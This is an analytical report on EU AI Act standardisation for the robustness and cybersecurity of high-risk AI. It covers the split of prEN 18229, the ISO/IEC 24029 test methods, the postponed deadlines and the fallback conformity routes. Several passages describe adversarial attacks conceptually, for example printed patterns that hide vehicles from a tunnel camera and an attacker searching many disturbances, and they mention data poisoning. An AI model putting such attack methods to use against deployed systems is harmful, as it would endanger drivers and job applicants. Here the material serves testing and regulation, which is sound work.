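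In June 2026, the catalogue entry for the CEN draft gave 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. This is plausible, because EN 18286 took a little under six months to go from the end of its enquiry to adoption, even with a failed vote, and the same interval would put the adoption of prEN 18282 in mid-January. The Commission would then have less than seven weeks to assess and cite the standard before its request expires on 28 February, compared with the roughly three months it took for EN 18286.

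## The robustness standard and its split from accuracy in 2026

Article 15(4) concerns unintended failures, such as those caused by a dirty lens or a dead camera, while the cybersecurity draft deals with deliberate attempts to make an AI system fail. JTC 21 assigned unintended failures to Working Group 4, on foundational and societal aspects. The group's robustness text has moved from one document to another twice since 2024, and by early December 2026 it had apparently not reached enquiry.

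### From one framework to five parts

Robustness was originally covered in a single document along with logging, transparency, human oversight and accuracy, according to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, an undated call for volunteers. The committee was "urgently looking for experts" on accuracy and robustness. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN, dates the start of the project to 20 March 2024.

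In 2025 the committee divided the framework. Accuracy and robustness became Part 2, which DIN dates to 15 May, and the other three subjects stayed in Part 1. ETUC reported in December that the committee was launching internal ballots on both parts. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the Serbian catalogue entry for Part 2, lists a comment period that ended on 6 January 2026. The public enquiry was due to follow in February, but the committee instead divided the framework again. According to ISS, on 11 March the framework had a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. By the end of May, Part 3 covered only human oversight. DIN dates the start of both Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness, to 4 August.

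The catalogues differ on what Part 2 now covers. The most recent DIN entry is still titled "Accuracy and robustness", but its description is about transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists Part 2 as "Transparency". Since accuracy and robustness have their own parts, the DIN title is almost certainly out of date, and the numbering is as follows.

| Part of prEN 18229 | Subject | Latest step on public record |
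|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Enquiry from 28 May 2026; publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| 2 | Transparency | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | German public enquiry until 7 October 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | Project start on 4 August 2026 |
| 5 | Robustness | Project start on 4 August 2026 |

CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have given a reason for the split. One likely motive is that the five parts now match five consecutive lines of the Commission's request, in the same order, which should make it easier to check each part against the law. Another is speed, since a subject that is ready no longer has to wait for the others. Logging, for example, went to enquiry within three months of the committee creating a separate part for transparency and human oversight. If speed was a motive, accuracy and robustness were the least ready of the five.

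DIN gives no planned dates for Part 5. The committee had already balloted a text on robustness, but the timetable is still tight. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the entry for Part 1, allows a year from the start of the enquiry to publication. At that pace, a robustness draft that went to enquiry in January 2027 would appear in January 2028, a month after the Act's requirements start to apply to the first group of high-risk systems. Skipping the formal vote, which CEN-CENELEC allowed as an exceptional measure in October 2025, would save some of that time.

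The split also changed the documents' stated scope. The original framework was to contain "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular sectors and uses. StandICT.eu describes the accuracy part as containing requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector", and mentions no such method. DIN's entry for the robustness part has no description yet, but the other parts share this wording. Tamponi and colleagues had already criticised the planned standards for being less detailed than the Commission's request requires, and the new scopes do not resolve that criticism.

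The logging draft adapts general requirements in another way. The provider has to identify the harm that a failure could cause, and the draft adds duties based on that harm. If the harm would be irreversible, for example, the provider must keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. The robustness part could use the same method to set which systems need a backup or how many tests a provider must run.

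### What Article 15(4) asks the drafters to specify

Requirements are easiest to write for faults. The provider of the tunnel system could disconnect each camera in turn and check that the signals turn red within two seconds. An assessor could repeat the test and get the same result.

Unusual inputs are harder to cover because someone has to decide which ones to include. In a tunnel, fog and headlight glare will certainly affect the camera's images, and a loose horse might one day appear in them. A workable clause would require the provider to describe the system's intended operating conditions, list the disturbances expected there, and set a limit on missed vehicles for each disturbance.

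Some conditions will fall outside any such list, so systems also need fail-safe plans. Recital 75 of the Act, reproduced in *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, mentions mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation" when it detects anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. A standard has to make the provider define those boundaries and the safe state. In the tunnel, the safe state is a red light, but a system that closes the road whenever the picture blurs will cause queues, and its operators may switch it off. Recruitment software has no equally obvious safe state. If it stops and nobody reads the waiting CVs before the post is filled, the applicants lose their chance. The test therefore needs to count unnecessary stops as well as missed ones.

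Feedback loops are the hardest to test because they develop after release. Before selling a recruitment system that keeps learning, a provider could run the cycle of selection and retraining ten times on simulated applicants and see whether the share of interviews going to one university's graduates grows. The result would depend on how realistic the simulation was. Once the system is in use, the employer could have people assess a random sample of applicants without seeing the system's scores, which would give the provider some data that the system had not influenced.

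### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The drafters can draw test methods from the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks, which distinguishes three kinds of assessment. Statistical methods measure how often a network fails on a sample of inputs. Formal methods prove that the network behaves correctly on every input within stated limits. Empirical methods rely on trials and observation, such as parking real cars in a closed tunnel.

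ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), Part 1 of a series, is a technical report that gives an overview. Part 2, on formal methods, followed in 2023. CEN and CENELEC opened a project to adopt Part 2 as a European standard, but the last dated step listed in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* is the end of a review in January 2023. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), covers statistical methods and was out for ballot as a draft international standard in December 2025.

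Part 3 requires the provider to define the system's intended domain, the range of inputs it is meant to handle. It distinguishes problems inside that domain from problems outside it. For a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany, background noise is an in-domain problem, while Austrian German is outside the domain. Testing the recogniser on Austrian speakers lets users know what to expect, but does not make it suitable for those speakers.

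The draft describes several measurements, two of which are the most practical. One compares performance under normal and disturbed conditions, and the system is considered robust if the drop is below a threshold. The other applies a particular disturbance to many inputs and counts failures. For example, a tester might add typing errors to 1,000 CVs and count how many scores change, without needing to know the correct scores. The draft also describes two methods for comparing models, one based on how well a network separates its classes and the other on the geometry of its outputs, but advises against using either as an absolute test.

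The provider must set and justify the threshold before testing, based on the task, the context and good practice. The draft gives no values, but it requires the provider to test disturbances in meaningful combinations as well as individually, and to keep checking the system on new data after release.

The size of a performance drop can be misleading without the starting performance. A model that detects 99% of stopped vehicles in clear air and 94% in fog would fail a requirement that limits the drop to three percentage points. A model that detects 80% in clear air and 78% in fog would pass, although it misses more than three times as many vehicles in fog as the first model. A robustness requirement of this kind makes sense only together with an accuracy requirement, which the committee has now put in a separate document.

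Part 3 also requires a network that keeps learning to be robust on both its old and its new data. This would detect a system whose performance on the old data has declined, but it could miss a feedback loop. For example, a recruitment model that increasingly favours one university may perform very well on the new data, because those data describe people the model selected.

The series covers only neural networks, but the AI Act also applies to other kinds of AI, such as systems based on decision trees. Working Group 4 therefore cannot rely on the series for everything. The group could still require providers to use Part 3 where it fits, much as the logging draft requires them to use a forthcoming ISO/IEC standard on logging.

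### What 3,000 successful tests establish

Suppose the tunnel provider takes 3,000 recordings of stopped vehicles, adds to each a disturbance drawn at random from a list of fog, soot, glare and vibration, and finds that the system detects every vehicle. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

The chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 tests falls to 5% when the failure rate p is 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.1%. If the rate were any higher, the provider would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so it can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. A single failure would have raised that limit to about 0.16%.

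The figure applies only to disturbances sampled in the same way, so it does not cover smoke, which was not on the list. Also, 3,000 frames showing the same ten vehicles would not count as 3,000 independent tests.

Statistical testing also provides very little assurance against an attacker. If one disturbance in 10,000 hides a vehicle from the model, the provider's 3,000 tests would miss the problem about 74% of the time. Someone with a copy of the model could try 50,000 disturbances, would have a better than 99% chance of finding one that works, and could then use it on every trip. Ruling that out would take a proof that covers every permitted disturbance. The ISO/IEC draft notes that statistical methods can explore more of the input space and find counterexamples, but describes them as "not sound", meaning that they guarantee nothing about untested inputs.

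### Consistency over repeated tries

Many AI systems can also give different answers to the same input, which a test with one try per input will not reveal. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* on 18 recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them, in 136 families of one original and three close variants. Every model answered each question six times, and the team used these answers to estimate how often the model would get a whole family right, with four tries at each of the four questions.

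| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. These figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the team kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. They are better evidence that single-try scores understate the differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 is less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29 points behind when every answer has to be right.

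About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right on some tries and wrong on others. The distinction matters for a fail-safe design because a second look a moment later will probably find a van that the tunnel system missed at random, but won't help if the system always misses that van.

Backups can share a weakness too. In one family of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant but had little trouble with the other three. A provider that follows the Act's suggestion of redundancy by adding a second image model, even from a different company, may find that both miss the same van. A radar sensor would be a more independent backup.

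Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the stricter measure fell from 80.5% to 63.1% when it was set to reason less before answering. A test is therefore informative only if it uses the settings of the product on sale. Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to perform "consistently", so the robustness part has a good legal basis for requiring tests to repeat each input and try close variants of it.

### Adversarial inputs and the gap between the two standards

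CEN lists adversarial examples in the scope of prEN 18282, the cybersecurity standard. Part 3 of ISO/IEC 24029, however, treats adversarial robustness as a kind of in-domain robustness and gives adversarial testing as an example of how to measure a performance drop. If Working Group 4 adopted that approach unchanged, it could create the duplication that the ENISA study warned of in 2023.

Duplicate tests would waste money, but it would be worse if each group left a problem to the other. Suppose a delivery firm prints a large photograph of an empty road on the back of its vans, and the tunnel camera fails to detect them, as it would fail to detect a van with a pattern designed to fool it. The firm did not intend an attack, so the cybersecurity standard arguably does not apply. The failure falls under Article 15(4), but a robustness test based on fog and soot would not find it. To find such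 accidental failures, the provider would need to use the same search methods as an attacker.

Insiders are also hard to classify. A tunnel operator who is tired of false alarms might turn a camera towards the wall. He is not an "unauthorised third party", and turning the camera is hardly an error or a fault. AESIA's guide advises providers to include reasonably foreseeable misuse in their robustness analysis, which would cover him. CEN's cybersecurity draft also mentions foreseeable misuse, but only as something to consider when resisting unauthorised third parties.

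Natural conditions and attacks can also combine. A printed pattern might fool the system only when the lens is dirty, and an attacker can wait for that. The robustness tests would include dirt but no patterns, and the security tests might include patterns but only with a clean lens, so the system could pass both and still fail in the tunnel.

JTC 21 has a forum that could deal with such cases. According to ETUC, the forum's members look for gaps and overlaps between the working groups' standards and use specific examples to decide which document each provision belongs in. They have had little to compare so far, because the cybersecurity draft went to enquiry three months before the separate robustness project began. If the finished cybersecurity standard leaves something out, the robustness part will have to cover it. The simplest solution would be for the robustness part to cover any input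 that makes the system fail, whatever its origin, unless the cybersecurity standard expressly deals with it.

### AESIA's interim advice

Until a robustness standard exists, providers can use AESIA's guide, which the agency developed in Spain's regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial scheme for AI systems, and last revised on 10 December 2025. It is not binding and gives no presumption of conformity. It sets out a cycle of six steps:

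1. Decide how robust the system needs to be, in what respects, and how to measure it.
2. Plan experiments, using statistical, formal or empirical methods or a mixture.
3. Run them and record the data and results.
4. Compare the results with the chosen metrics.
5. Interpret them together, including how they change over time.
6. Decide whether the system is robust enough and, if not, return to the step that needs correcting.

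One of the guide's worked examples is a system that flags false reports made to the authorities. The main danger is that it will dismiss a genuine complaint because of a stray word. The provider takes equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces 5% of the words in each at random, and checks whether the classification changes. This is a sensible test for accidental variations in wording, but it has the same limit as the 3,000 tunnel recordings, because someone who files a false report chooses the words carefully.

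AESIA also expects the provider to give the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, a way to monitor robustness after the sale and report any decline. If robustness falls below the documented level and the provider cannot restore it, the provider should correct the documentation and notify the deployers. If nobody can guarantee adequate robustness, the system should be able to shut down in a controlled way. The deployer's staff need enough training to recognise a decline, which is a demanding requirement for a personnel department that has bought a promotion system.

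The guide is too ambitious in telling providers to verify "global" robustness as well as "local" robustness around particular inputs. It defines global robustness as a guarantee over all possible inputs in a valid range, which nobody can currently give for a large image or language model. In its example of a promotion system, AESIA concedes that no suitable formal method is available and uses statistical and empirical tests instead.

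It also names prEN 18229-2 as the future "foundational standard" for accuracy and robustness. That was correct in December 2025, but the number now refers to the draft on transparency.

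## The postponed deadlines and the substitutes for a missing standard

The AI Act's requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. These systems, such as recruitment software and the road-tunnel system, fall under the rules because of what people use them for. AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as lifts and toys, had a further year. By autumn 2025 it was clear that JTC 21 would not finish the cybersecurity and robustness standards in time, so the EU changed the dates.

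### From a conditional start to fixed dates

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the AI Act to link the start of the high-risk rules to "the availability of standards or other support tools". The rules would start six or 12 months after the Commission decided that providers had enough support, depending on the type of system. If that decision came late or never, the rules would start anyway on two final dates.

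Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept the final dates and dropped the condition. Parliament voted on amendments in March 2026 and on 16 June adopted the text agreed with the Council, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old start date.

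| High-risk systems | Original start | Commission's proposal | Adopted start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 2 August 2026 | Six months after its decision, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| In regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after its decision, or 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

Fixed dates are easier to plan around. Under the proposal, the provider of a stand-alone system might have had only six months' notice, half the time Kilian estimated companies need to implement a standard. The condition would also have let JTC 21's delays postpone the law, at least until the final dates, and many of the committee's experts work for companies that will have to comply with the law.

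The drawback of a fixed date is that the rules apply from that date whether or not the standards exist. In recital 40 of the amending regulation, Parliament and the Council called on the Commission to have support measures in place "in due time", but a recital creates no binding duty.

### Other changes that affect the standards

Parliament and the Council also added a paragraph to Article 40, which covers harmonised standards. The Commission must now ask the European standards organisations, "without undue delay", for documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together. For example, the maker of a lift whose AI system detects people in the doorway could follow one document instead of reconciling two. But according to a recital, these documents should build on AI Act standards that the Commission has already cited, so work on the parts about cybersecurity and robustness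 can hardly begin until the basic standards are finished.

Machinery moves out of the AI Act's direct scope, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards or common specifications, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity with the machinery rules. A gap in JTC 21's work would therefore also affect manufacturers of machinery such as factory robots.

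The later dates also enlarge an exemption for older products. The Act does not apply to a high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start, unless its design later changes significantly. According to a recital, one lawfully sold unit exempts later units of the same type and model. If the tunnel provider sells its first system in November 2027, it can keep selling that design for years without meeting Article 15. But if it designed the system for public authorities, it must still comply by 2 August 2030.

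This exemption could discourage security improvements. If someone published a printed pattern that hides vans from the tunnel camera, and the provider had to replace its image model to defeat it, the replacement might count as a significant change and bring the whole system under the Act. The system would stay exempt if the provider left the weakness in place.

### The case for and against postponement

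The legislators argued mainly that the missing standards, guidance and national authorities had made compliance more expensive than expected. They also feared that countries would interpret the requirements differently. A provider that built its own test programme in 2026 might have had to rebuild it once the standard appeared. The European Commission estimated that the whole package of amendments would save €297 million to €433 million, but this figure does not isolate the savings from the delay.

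The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it regarded the amendments as "technical in nature". That phrase understates a 16-month delay to rules that protect job applicants and drivers. If recruitment software rejects someone in 2027 because another applicant manipulated its scores, that person cannot rely on Article 15. The delay also rewards the standards bodies for lateness, since they missed two deadlines and the EU then changed the law to accommodate them.

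Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticised the amendments from the opposite direction. She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and called the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly gave more time. She is right that the central difficulty remains, since the legislators did not amend Article 15 and its "appropriate level" of cybersecurity is as vague as before. But the standards' most obvious need was more time, and rewriting the requirements in 2026 would have forced JTC 21 to revise its drafts again.

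On balance, a delay was reasonable, because enforcing such general requirements without standards or national authorities would have produced much paperwork and probably little security. The length of the delay suits the cybersecurity standard better than the robustness standard. If the Commission cited the cybersecurity standard by the end of February 2027, providers of stand-alone systems would have nine months to apply it before their requirements start. The robustness standard will probably arrive after that start date.

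### The options without a cited standard

A provider has four other ways to show that it meets all or part of Article 15.

| Option | What the provider must show | AI-specific attacks | Robustness | Usable in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own documented solution | Evidence that the system meets Article 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with no presumption of conformity |
| Common specifications | Conformity with rules adopted by the Commission | If the rules include them | If the rules include it | No, none appear to exist |
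| Cybersecurity certificate | A certificate or statement under a recognised EU scheme | Only if the scheme covers them | No | Not in practice for AI-specific attacks |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Compliance with that act and the protection Article 15 requires | Yes, on the better reading | No | No, its main rules start on 11 December 2027 |

### The provider's own solution

The first option is the only one available now that covers everything. The provider's technical documentation must demonstrate compliance for deliberate attacks as well as faults and errors. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which independent assessors must accept.

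The provider can draw on JTC 21's cybersecurity draft, ETSI's EN 304 223 and the Spanish agency AESIA's robustness guide, so that it can at least explain its choice of tests when an authority asks. It should expect to revise its work, because the final standard may differ from the draft.

Most providers of stand-alone systems can assess their own systems even if no standard exists. But without harmonised standards or common specifications, providers of biometric systems need a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state.

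The amended Article 43 creates a similar problem for some products. Suppose a toy contains an AI system that stops the motor when a child's finger comes too close. Toy law lets manufacturers assess their own products if they apply the relevant harmonised standards. If the AI system is high-risk, the manufacturer can now do this only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's design requirements. If no standard or common specification covered robustness, the toy would have to go to a notified body, however good the manufacturer's own tests were.

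There may not be many assessors qualified to do this, so the European Parliament and Council allowed notified bodies under existing product laws to assess AI systems too, provided they have already passed certain checks on their competence and independence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

In November 2025 the European Commission said it was preparing guidance on how to apply the high-risk requirements in practice. The guidance could make self-written evidence less risky by explaining what "appropriate" means for a tunnel or a recruitment system, but it would not create a presumption of conformity.

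### Common specifications

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission itself adopts. Under Article 41 of the AI Act, a system that follows them is presumed to conform with the requirements they cover, as it would be if it followed a cited standard. They could cover both deliberate attacks and robustness.

The Commission can adopt them only under certain conditions. It must have requested a harmonised standard, and one of the following must be true:

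- No European standards organisation accepted the request.
- The standards did not arrive by the deadline.
- The standards do not adequately address fundamental rights.
- The standards do not comply with the request.

Another condition is that the Official Journal contains no reference to a harmonised standard covering the requirements, and that the Commission does not expect to publish one "within a reasonable period". EN 18286 does not prevent this condition from being met, because it covers providers' quality management and not the design requirements for their systems.

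CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of 31 August 2025, which satisfies the first part of the test. The second part is harder to meet for cybersecurity, because CEN plans to publish that standard in January 2027 and the Commission could reasonably expect to cite it. The Commission has a stronger case on robustness, because that standard will probably not appear before 2028. If the Commission's request expires in February 2027 without an extension or replacement, the Commission could hardly expect to cite either standard.

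Before drafting the specifications, the Commission must tell the member states' standardisation committee that the conditions are met. It must also consult the AI Act's advisory forum, which includes industry and civil society, and put the final text to a vote of member states. Once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the overlapping specifications. A provider could therefore prepare for one set of rules and then have to switch to another.

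Common specifications also put more pressure on providers than a harmonised standard does. A provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the specifications required the tunnel system to resist 20 printed patterns, a provider that relied on radar instead would have to explain why radar protects drivers just as well.

If the Commission wrote the rules itself, it would still have to resolve the dispute over which attacks to test and how many failures to accept. Its officials might do so faster, because they would not need consensus among hundreds of experts, but they would face the same shortage of expertise. The academics quoted by the University of Birmingham hoped the drafting would be more open, which would depend on how the Commission runs the consultation.

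Copying a mature draft would be quicker but might raise copyright problems. *Common Specifications*, by the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium, describes the copyright question as unresolved. It also warns that extending common specifications to more laws before the EU reforms its standardisation system could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. For the AI Act, that risk has to be weighed against the possibility of having no robustness standard when the requirements start to apply.

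### A cybersecurity certificate

Under Article 42(2), a high-risk system is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 if it has a certificate or statement of conformity from an EU cybersecurity scheme that comes under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019 and is referenced in the Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the certificate or statement covers.

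That limit makes the option much less useful. The EU's first scheme, EUCC, uses the Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating the security of IT products such as smart cards. The manufacturer lists the product's security functions, and evaluators check them. If the tunnel provider certified its cameras, the certificate might show that intruders cannot replace the camera software, but not that the image model detects a van with a printed pattern on its doors, unless the evaluation included that attack.

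An evaluation could in principle include AI-specific attacks, but someone would first have to write the tests, and no EU scheme designed for such attacks appears to be available. A certificate is therefore most useful today as evidence about the conventional security problems that JTC 21's draft leaves to other standards. It gives no presumption of conformity for robustness, because Article 42(2) mentions only cybersecurity.

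### The Cyber Resilience Act

Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) goes further. A high-risk AI system that meets its conditions is "deemed to comply" with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The conditions are that:

- the product meets the CRA's security requirements,
- the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities as the CRA requires, and
- the declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer states that the product complies, demonstrates the level of protection required by Article 15.

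The CRA's requirements include protecting data and limiting exposure to attack, but they do not list adversarial examples or data poisoning. The third condition prevents a provider from avoiding most of the work on AI-specific attacks by meeting only these general requirements. The tunnel provider also has to deal with the printed pattern, because evidence about passwords and software updates alone cannot demonstrate the protection that Article 15 requires. A recital to the AI Act supports this reading, since it provides that the CRA risk assessment of a high-risk AI system should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks.

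Article 12 therefore reduces duplicate paperwork more than technical work. Without a standard for AI-specific attacks, a provider still has to work out under either law how much resistance is enough.

The CRA could even be stricter on one point. Based on the manufacturer's risk assessment and where applicable, it requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses an attacker could use in practice. A published pattern that reliably hides vans in real tunnels might count as one. On a strict reading, the provider could not sell the system until it dealt with the pattern, even if the system met whatever success rate an AI standard allowed. Most image models have some adversarial examples, so authorities would need to distinguish practical attacks from those that work only in a laboratory.

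In 2026 the European Parliament and Council repeated the rule in a new Article 42(3) of the AI Act to make it more visible, and stated that the relationship between the two laws should not change. A recital explaining the rule refers to compliance "in so far as" the declaration covers the requirements, which suggests partial credit, but the article requires all the conditions to be met. A provider whose declaration covers poisoning but not adversarial examples may therefore get no credit for covering poisoning.

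Article 12 expressly leaves the requirements on accuracy and robustness unchanged, so the provider still has to test for fog and dirty lenses separately. The article applies only to products within the CRA's scope. The tunnel cameras and their software would normally be covered, but recruitment software that employers use only through a website may not be, because the CRA does not generally regulate stand-alone online services. The CRA also does not cover medical devices, which have their own law.

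The CRA's main obligations start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the requirements for stand-alone AI systems. A manufacturer can prepare its evidence earlier, but it cannot count on the CRA's Article 12 when the AI requirements first apply.

### The Cyber Resilience Act standards

The standards for the CRA are also still in progress. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI share the work under the Commission's request of February 2025. JTC 13, the cybersecurity committee, is responsible for the general standards. ETSI and several CEN and CENELEC committees are writing standards for particular products, such as web browsers and smart cards.

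| Subject | Deadline in the February 2025 request |
|---|---|
| General method for secure design, and vulnerability handling | 30 August 2026 |
| Particular product types | 30 October 2026 |
| General technical security measures | 30 October 2027 |

On 7 July 2026 the European Commission gave notice in its *Draft standardisation request amending Commission Implementing Decision C(2025)618* (2026) that these dates may change. Even on the original timetable, the standards on general security measures would arrive only six weeks before the CRA's main obligations start.

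A cited CRA standard would help the tunnel provider with ordinary security, including the first two conditions of Article 12. It would not by itself satisfy the third condition unless it also covered attacks on AI models. The most natural source of evidence for the third condition is JTC 21's own cybersecurity standard, so Article 12 is useful alongside that standard but is a poor replacement for it.

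### The October 2026 reform proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the 2012 regulation on standardisation, under which it requested standards for the AI Act. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), an article for the open-technology group OpenForum Europe, lists problems with the 2012 regulation, including uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and slow adaptation to software. The Commission hopes to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, according to *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026).

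That target would not have sped up the AI standards much. EN 18286 took 38 months from the Commission's first request, and the cybersecurity standard will have taken about 44 if CEN publishes it in January 2027. Only the robustness standard, at perhaps 56 months, would exceed the target. The AI Act ran into difficulty because it allowed even less time than the reformed system would.

Clearer deadlines for requested standards would help only if missing them had consequences, since JTC 21 already had clear dates and missed them. The proposal also clarifies when the Commission may use common specifications as a "targeted fallback". If the new rules replaced the vague "reasonable period" with a fixed number of months, CEN and CENELEC would know when they risked losing control of a subject. However, Article 41 of the AI Act has its own conditions for common specifications, so legislators would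 also have to align those with the new regulation.

The Commission also wants to make more use of technical specifications from outside the European system, under defined conditions and safeguards. It could then use a specialist group's test methods for language models without waiting for JTC 21 to write its own. But an outside document would still have to fit the AI Act. Recognising ISO/IEC 27090, for example, would achieve little, because it is only guidance. Other standards organisations could also help with urgent or highly specialised technical work, which might ease the shortage of experts.

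Interim documents could make the most practical difference. The proposal would allow them to support conformity before the full standard is finished. If such a rule had existed in 2026, the Commission might have recognised the finished parts of the cybersecurity draft and left the disputed tests for later. But it might also have given early legal weight to mistakes, such as the draft's narrow definition of an adversarial example. To be safe, the rule would need to set a short expiry date for interim documents and require a clear statement of what they leave out.

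Other provisions address complaints about access. The Commission would make standards developed under EU law available free of charge through dedicated repositories, and would require standards bodies to be more transparent and to involve small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities. Free access would let outside researchers check the attack tests in the finished cybersecurity standard without buying it, but it would come too late for the 2026 enquiry, when criticism could most easily have changed the text.

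Small businesses doubt that the proposal goes far enough. SMEunited, which represents them at EU level, argued in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal risks reducing the role of standards to supporting EU legislation, when they also help small businesses compete. In Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, three organisations welcomed the aims but called for stronger representation. This concern is relevant to AI security because faster drafting with outside specialists could favour companies that can send them.

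Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, and they are unlikely to finish in time to help with the first AI standards. The Digital Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, under a legal deadline. Even at that speed, the new regulation would enter into force in June 2027, less than six months before the requirements for stand-alone systems start. According to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*, the Commission had also planned to revise the EU's general rules on product law and market surveillance at the same time, and a larger package could take longer to negotiate. The reform is more likely to affect revisions of the AI standards and the new documents that combine them with product law.
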